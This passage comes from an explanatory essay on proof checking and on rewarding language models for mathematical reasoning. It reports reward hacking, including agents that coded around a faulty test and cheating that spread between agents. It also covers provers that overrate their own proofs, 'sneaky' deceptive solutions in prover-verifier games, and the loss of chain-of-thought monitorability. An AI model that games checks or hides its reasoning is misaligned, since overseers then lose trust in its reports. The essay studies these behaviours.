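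The large formal proofs are the best evidence that accepted proofs are robust, because a computer checked every step, not only the suspicious ones. The classification had 34 noteworthy problems in roughly 15,000 pages, about one every 440 pages, and none was fatal. The Kepler proof had hundreds of small errors, but they didn't invalidate it either. However, Hales and Axiom chose famous theorems that experts already believed.

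These results therefore support confidence in theorems that many people have studied and used, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary papers with a handful of readers. Gehrunger's AI search found serious errors in some preprints, which is a reason for caution about such papers, although many of the preprints may not yet have been refereed. A fairer test would be to formalise a random sample of old journal papers, including ones that nobody cites. This is now practical at the speed of Axiom's project.

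## Training models on checked answers, checked steps or formal proofs

Language models learn what counts as a good argument partly through reinforcement learning, whereas Castelnuovo, Heaviside and Voevodsky learned it from teachers, referees and their own mistakes. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader misses a mistake, training reinforces it. Developers therefore have to choose between strict and loose checking during training, long before the model writes a paper.

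### Three ways to score the same solution

Suppose a model has to work out 12 − (5 − 3), which is 10, and writes:

1. 12 − (5 − 3) = 12 − 5 − 3
2. 12 − 5 − 3 = 12 − 2
3. 12 − 2 = 10

Line 1 removes the brackets without changing −3 to +3, so its left side equals 10 but its right side equals 4. Line 2 subtracts 3 from 5 first instead of working from left to right, and this second error cancels the first, bringing the result back to 10.

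An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A program compares the model's answer, 10, with the stored answer and awards full marks, so training makes all three lines more likely. A model that learned line 2 would get 12 − 5 − 3 wrong. This method is attractive because nobody has to read the solution, so grading takes almost no work.

Process supervision gives feedback on every step of a solution. Typically, people label the steps of some sample solutions, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from the labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities is one way to score the whole solution. If the reward model gives the lines of a three-line solution 0.05, 0.10 and 0.98, the solution scores about 0.005. A correct three-line solution with 0.98 on every line scores about 0.94, so training favours the correct one.

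Multiplying the line scores favors short solutions even when longer ones are sound. A 30-line solution that scores 0.98 on every line gets only 0.55 overall.

The third signal comes from a proof assistant, which strictly checks the proof a model submits but not the reasoning that produced it. According to Asperti and colleagues, it can check during training whether the whole proof succeeded and whether a particular command was valid. If the model submits the three lines above as a Lean proof, Lean rejects the first line because 10 is not 4. But the model could also write the three lines as private working and submit only the claim 12 − (5 − 3) = 10 with the one-word proof `rfl`. Lean would accept it, and training would reinforce the bad working along with the good proof.

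### Answer feedback against step feedback

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 school word problems and measured the share of test problems with a wrong final answer. They also took 200 problems that each version of the model had answered correctly and asked people to look for faulty steps.

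| How the model learned | Wrong final answers | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded by a reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitated human solutions, then rewarded by a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the model's final answer was the most common one among 96 attempts. In the other two, the reward model also helped to choose among the attempts, so the fairest comparisons are within each pair. In both pairs, the number of wrong answers is nearly the same, but there are more hidden errors where the feedback came only from final answers. The hidden-error figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of two rates: 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault, and 31.7% if one was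 enough.

The results in the third row are surprisingly good for a method that used no step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels they had learned from. This may be because bad steps seldom lead to the right whole number in school arithmetic, so checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. The lowest error rates in the study, 12.7% and 3.4%, came from combining such a reward model with imitation of human solutions.

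The following year OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems and found a clearer advantage for step feedback. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many solutions written by the same model. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On recent school and contest exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

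That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed, using their best step-trained model instead of human labellers. Step labels still gave better results. They also tried two kinds of outcome label. Labels from the large reward model, which could reject a right answer with bad reasoning, worked noticeably better than labels from a program that checked only the answer. So part of the advantage came from catching solutions like the one with the cancelling errors. But they tested only how well reward models choose between finished solutions, and didn't use one to train the model that wrote them.

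Human labels for 800,000 steps are expensive, and a proof assistant can supply some of them instead. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 ordinary written proofs without any human annotation. Claude Opus 5 audited 52 of the proofs labelled "correct" and disputed only one. The error labels were less reliable. Of 30 steps labelled as mathematical mistakes, the audit judged 13 sound, and most of those had been labelled mistakes because the Lean version failed for a technical reason. Training on such labels would teach a model to avoid some sound steps.

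### What does it cost to make a solution easy to check?

A solution can be correct and still be hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

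To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, or "prover", to convince a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest sneaky solutions, so that old tricks stopped working. The verifier saw one solution at a time, unlike in a debate between models.

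By the end of this training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before it, and the model solved many more problems. But it achieved only about half the improvement that came from rewarding correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the gap at 60% accuracy against 80%.

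The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak, unclear solutions. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. They also tested only one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers.

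Later findings differ on how general the tax is. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether much weaker models could finish a problem when given the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning, using 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came eleventh for helpfulness, though Kimi-K2-Thinking, among the three most accurate, came first. The correlation is weak, and the models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so this is only modest evidence that accuracy makes reasoning harder to follow.

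A training experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle with an outcome reward. They removed the answer from the model's reasoning and asked another model to work it out from what remained, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two results matched. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, even though accuracy generally rose. On a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, the trained model restated the instructions in general terms and then gave an answer, without writing down any of the intermediate grids.

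Yu and colleagues then added the sufficiency score to the reward. The reasoning became easier to check, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could earn the extra reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained after the researchers removed such copies. On eight tasks where the reasoning had been especially poor, they first trained the model on several hundred worked examples from a stronger one. This raised both sufficiency and final accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

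These results don't contradict Kirchner and colleagues, because the test of sufficiency is much more lenient. Reasoning can pass it with steps missing, and the experiment included no solutions designed to fool the checker. Asking a model to show enough working probably does little harm to its performance, but asking for working that a much weaker reader can check against deliberate deception may do more.

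### Grading the whole proof

Final answers are useless as a reward when the task is to prove something, because the problem already states the conclusion. They are also a poor guide to whether a model can write proofs, and a reward based on them gives a right answer the same credit whether or not the proof behind it is correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges, all former Olympiad contestants or national finalists, graded 5,062 proofs by six AI models. On problems with a final answer, requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

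Expert judges are too slow and expensive to score every attempt during training, so developers need automatic graders. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged 90.8% of proofs correctly, about as well as a human judge. But a grader that is accurate on average can still make systematic mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them in training. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme gave the weakest proofs 1.7 points too many on a seven-point scale. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a grader whose marks correlated at 0.87 with human experts' marks on an advanced set of problems, but which missed some high-level logical errors and was too harsh on some correct but unconventional solutions. A model trained against such a grader could learn to write conventional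 proofs that contain high-level logical errors.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a verifier, which grades proofs, together with a prover. Experts first gave each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to the expert's.

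This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

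The prover had a similar weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the verifier could easily find mistakes. They made the prover submit a self-assessment with every proof, and calculated its reward as

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

If the self-assessment is otherwise well argued, this gives:

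| Finished proof | Reward for an honest assessment | Reward for claiming it is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0.24 | 0 |

Jaffe and Quinn asked authors to label the gaps in their arguments. This reward also gives the model an incentive to look for gaps, and it is much larger for repairing a gap than for admitting one.

As the prover improved, the verifier had to improve too. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the checking model to confirm any errors it found. If repeated attempts found no confirmed error, the proof became a new example of correct work. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. It depends on repeated attempts eventually exposing any error, which won't happen if the verifier consistently misses it, like the graders that passed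 flawed proofs eight times out of eight.

Human experts checked the final results. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. A model trained with strict grading of its written proofs can therefore perform very well. It is unknown whether looser grading would have worked even better, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model that way.

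### Formal and natural-language systems at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth 7 points, so 42 is a perfect score.

| System | Proof language | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (DeepMind, 2024) | Lean, and a special language for geometry | 28 points, silver level | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others |
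| Gemini Deep Think (DeepMind, 2025) | English | 35 points, gold level | Contest limit |
| Experimental model (OpenAI, 2025) | English | 35 points, gold level | Contest limit |
| Seed-Prover (ByteDance, 2025) | Lean | Five of six problems | Beyond the contest limit, one after the deadline |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (DeepSeek, 2025) | English | Five of six problems | Run after the contest, with no contest limit |

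In 2024, people translated the problems into formal language before DeepMind's systems began. In 2025, Deep Think and OpenAI's model read the problems in ordinary language, although DeepMind had given Deep Think some worked solutions and general advice about Olympiad problems. The contest's coordinators graded Deep Think's proofs, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its model's. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a great deal of computation on each hard problem, starting with 64 proofs and producing 64 assessments of each. It then improved the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments.

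The table can't show whether natural language overtook formal proof between 2024 and 2025, or which kind of reward teaches a model to reason better. The 2025 systems had another year of progress behind them, and the companies used different and mostly undisclosed amounts of computation. In 2025, Seed-Prover also solved as many problems in Lean as the others did in English. An Olympiad proof is only a page or two long, so these results are weak evidence about tasks in which errors accumulate over days of work.

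Dekoninck and colleagues made a more direct comparison on university-level problems in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many problems as Goedel-Prover-V2, then the best system working in Lean. Where a problem had a final answer, they gave it to Gemini in advance because the formal systems also received it. They explain that the strongest general models were still bad at writing Lean, so developers had to rely on specially trained models that lacked much of the general models' ability. The gap therefore reflected poor fluency in Lean more than any disadvantage of requiring formal proof. It has narrowed a lot since, as Axiom's 43 million lines of Lean show.

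### Must the rough work be correct too?

People solving hard problems make guesses, try special cases and abandon most of what they try. Reasoning models do the same in a private scratchpad before they write an answer. A developer can grade the scratchpad, the finished solution or both.

Step feedback can penalize exploration. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to find the first major mistake, which included any step the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. They then counted every later step as incorrect too. Under this rule, a model that tries an idea, sees that it fails and goes back loses credit for everything after the false start. The rule did no visible harm on school word problems, where the model trained this way got 12.9% of answers wrong, against 12.7% for the best alternative. But those problems seldom need a false start, while Castelnuovo's work with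 his display cases involved many.

AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of DeepMind's 2024 system AlphaGeometry2, separates guessing from proving. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) explains that a language model suggests extra points to add to the diagram, and a symbolic program then derives everything that follows by valid rules. If a point doesn't help, the language model suggests another. A useless guess wastes some computing time but can't put a false step into the proof. AlphaGeometry2 reached gold-medal level on Olympiad geometry with an improved version of this method.

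Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their legibility tax arose partly because they had trained a model to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested that a second model could turn rough reasoning into a readable solution with little or no loss of accuracy.

Kim and Lee tested the suggestion. They trained one model, the solver, only to get right answers, and left it unchanged after that. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it, while keeping the final answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%. A single model trained in the style of Kirchner and colleagues was right on 22.3%.

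This small experiment is the most direct evidence that strictness does less harm when developers apply it only to the finished write-up. Kim and Lee used old, weak models and school word problems, and they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the single model had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of its poor score. If so, their result still supports giving a model private working space, but it is weaker evidence for the benefit of a separate translator.

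In their sufficiency experiment, Yu and colleagues rewarded the reasoning itself and saw no loss of accuracy, but they were asking for something other than correctness at every step. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) draws this distinction by counting reasoning as legible if a person can follow it, even when it is confused or explores wrong paths. A developer could therefore ask for readable reasoning without penalizing the model for false starts.

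Grading only the write-up may still change the private reasoning, since the same model usually produces both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Kim and Lee avoided the problem by using two models and freezing the first. Kirchner and colleagues warn that grading the private reasoning directly instead could teach a model to hide its intentions.

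Second, a translator can produce a convincing solution that has nothing to do with how the solver found the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer, even if it describes different reasoning. This hardly matters for a theorem, because a valid proof establishes the result however it was found. It matters much more when people want to know why a model took some action, because an explanation written afterwards could be easy to check and still leave out the real reason.

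## Errors in long chains of AI work

AI agents now work on a single task for hours or days, and each step relies on earlier ones. The simple compounding formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and that nobody repairs them. Experiments on AI systems show that both assumptions can fail.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave language models a very easy task that ran for many turns. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the correct totals after those words are 12 and 7. The models didn't have to plan anything or recall any facts.

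All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, the chance would not drop below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy also fell when Sinha and colleagues scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model added correctly to its own previous total. A model that wrote 13 instead of 12, then added −5 to get 8, would get the second turn right. Wrong totals carried into later turns therefore don't explain the decline.

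Accuracy could have fallen because the transcript was long or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was right, most models did worse than on turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors. One possible reason is that models learn to continue text in a likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

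These models had to answer immediately. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers. For the models that answered immediately, deleting the history also helped, but asking them to check their own work only partly fixed the problem.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

On realistic tasks, researchers often know only whether an AI agent succeeded in the end. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person takes to complete tasks on which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

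Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then its half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks.

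If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing one part fails the task, and that agents weren't good at recovering from mistakes. People did better than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded on more than 20% at that length.

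In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, changing k from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to 9%, but shortens the longest task it can do with 99% reliability from 52 seconds to 3 seconds.

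In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that success curves like METR's can't establish that agents become more reliable as they work, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. The average success rate is 63% at 10 minutes and 27% at an hour, whereas a single constant rate fitted to the first figure would predict only 6% at an hour. The failure rate across all tasks therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task.

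Zhao therefore compared models' accuracy on the same steps in a short task and a long one. The tasks were chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Even with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model's accuracy dropped more. Much of the decline in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

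*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Longer horizons alone can't show whether the failure rate is constant, because each 50% horizon is only one point on an agent's success curve. A 50% horizon of 24 hours, for example, would imply a 99% horizon of 21 minutes if the failure rate is constant (k = 1), but only 74 seconds if k = 0.6. Other evidence counts against a constant rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were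 hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, although the rate of growth was much more stable.

Ord's half-life is still a useful approximation near a 50% success rate, but it poorly predicts how long an agent can work at 99% reliability, which matters more to anyone who plans to rely on the result.

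### A million steps without an error

If long histories and earlier mistakes cause new errors, one remedy is to give each step to a fresh model that sees neither. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

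Each call to the model GPT-4.1 mini handled one move. The prompt gave the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned its move and the new position for the next call. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this would still produce about a thousand mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues therefore called the model several times for each move and accepted the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other answer. If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

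p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 99.9%, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Expected mistakes in the puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 998,000 | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 997 million | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. This took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. In this example, each vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so a lead of four would be enough for a task a thousand times longer.

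The formula assumes that the calls make independent mistakes. In practice, the model repeatedly got some moves wrong, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and badly formatted answers were also suspect. Meyerson and colleagues discarded both kinds instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

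Voting also needs small steps, because a program has to recognise when two answers match. That is easy for a move such as "disk 3 from peg 1 to peg 2", but two correct proofs of the same theorem may not share a sentence. Larger steps also produce fewer correct answers to count. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, with a 1% chance of getting each move wrong, only about one call in 23,000 would be fully correct. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that majority voting on whole answers barely increased the number of steps a model could complete.

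If a model usually makes the same mistake, voting lowers the chance of getting the right answer. When only 40% of answers are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 23% of the time. Someone therefore has to check a sample of steps against known answers before relying on voting, as Meyerson and colleagues did. They could do this easily because the strategy in the prompt determined every correct move. The experiment shows that voting can carry out a known plan reliably, though an ordinary computer program could also have done that. It provides little evidence about tasks where the model has to find the plan.

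Isolating each step stops errors from building up in the context, according to *LEAD* (2026), which tests the same approach on two puzzles. But a model that sees only the current position can't find an earlier wrong move, so a mistake that wins the vote will probably stay.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Meyerson's voters couldn't see one another's answers, but agents working in teams usually can. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one agent cheats. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't finish. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

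Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. Most used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code that labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

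In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a statement that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Some of the 59 might have cheated anyway, because the sentence about acceptance was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, which may be why labelling it as rejected has a limited effect.

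The timing of a warning mattered more. After an honest teammate explained in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record already listed it as accepted.

Cheating also spread when nobody had approved it. Vaid planted one cheater in a network of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

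The habit of cheating didn't always last. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

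Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to copy a cheat. An ordinary mistake that doesn't help agents pass a test would probably spread less easily. The danger is greatest when the checker also misses a mistake, because passing the check gives other agents a reason to copy it.

### Where does a check do the most good?

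Models can also correct their errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, when allowed to reason, could add up 2,176 dictionary values in one response with at least 80% accuracy. Without self-correction, that would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step. The final sums don't show whether GPT-5 made so few errors or corrected some along the way.

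When a model can't be trusted to repair its own errors, checking partway through saves a lot of work. Take a 100-step task with a 1% chance of error at each step, and suppose a perfect check sends the agent back to the last point that passed. With one check at the end, the agent needs about 273 steps on average, because it often has to start again. With a check every 10 steps it needs about 111, and with a check after every step about 101. The first few checks save the most work. If mistakes also make later mistakes more likely, early checks save even more.

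In a team, the most valuable check comes just before work enters the shared record. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents raise warnings before that decision. A careless approval can be worse than none, as the 82% and 20% figures show. Deleting rejected work from the record instead of labeling it may also help. Vaid hasn't tested this, but deleting the history helped in Sinha's experiments.

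All this depends on a check that can recognise good work, which is often missing outside coding and mathematics. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks, but several votes from the same model would be weak evidence that one of its designs was good. Until models judge this kind of work better, a person needs to review the design before agents spend days building on it.

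## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: publishing before everything was checked

A mathematician who posts a paper has normally checked the proof and takes the blame if it is wrong. In 2026 AI companies began posting proofs that nobody on their staff fully understood. A small test in February gave an early idea of how hard these proofs are to check, and in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once.

### First Proof

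Eleven mathematicians set up First Proof to find out whether AI could help with real research. They took ten lemmas (intermediate results on the way to bigger theorems) from their own unreleased papers, so that no model could look up the answers, and posted them on 5 February 2026 with a one-week deadline. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI systems at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten. OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. The best public models had solved only two in the organisers' own tests, and outside groups who linked several models together to catch mistakes added one more.

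OpenAI writes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The answer takes up only about six pages of *First Proof?* (2026), OpenAI's collection of all ten attempts.

OpenAI had its model and ChatGPT go back and forth over the proofs, but people made the important decisions. OpenAI's staff picked the best of several attempts at some problems, and asked the model to expand passages that experts found hard to verify. The organisers and other mathematicians then judged the results. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some of the bad proofs cited a published result as if it were stronger than it was, and in others the crucial mistake was deep inside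 a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a symplectic geometer and one of the organisers, said they had learned how difficult checking could be, partly because the models made mistakes that no human who knew the vocabulary would make. For the second round, the team planned to hire anonymous reviewers.

### What OpenAI released

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a model in training since late August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the parts closest to computer science, calls the manuscripts on one problem a family. One family contains an argument that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours.

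Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

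The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and each one it couldn't solve was a chance to produce a convincing but false proof. Suppose it correctly solved 360 and produced such a proof for 1% of the other 3,640. That would add about 36 false results, so about 9% of the results it put forward would be wrong. To bring this down to 1%, the model would have to produce a false proof for only about one in a thousand of the problems it failed to solve, unless a later check removed the false proofs.

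Lean was the strictest such check, but it covered less than half of the release. OpenAI counted formal proofs for 300 of 719 headline results, or 42%, excluding three withdrawn manuscripts. Leech and colleagues describe the same share as having a complete Lean certificate. Buzzard's post on Xena gives "around 45%", but he was counting papers that came with any Lean code, even if it didn't cover the whole paper. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's further estimate that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. Lean had therefore probably checked fewer than 42% of the main theorems by then.

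### One wrong sign and three withdrawn papers

One of the unformalised manuscripts was about Weil classes on abelian eightfolds. An abelian eightfold is an eight-dimensional analogue of a doughnut-shaped curve, and Weil classes are certain features of its topology. The manuscript was an attempt to show that these features come from smaller shapes given by polynomial equations, as the Hodge conjecture predicts.

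In one place the argument had +1 instead of −1. It relied on a theorem that holds only under a certain condition, and the wrong sign made that condition seem to hold. With the sign corrected, the condition failed, so the theorem did not apply. The same thing can happen in school algebra. The equation x² + c = 0 has no real solution if c is positive, so someone who writes c = 1 instead of c = −1 will miss the solutions 1 and −1.

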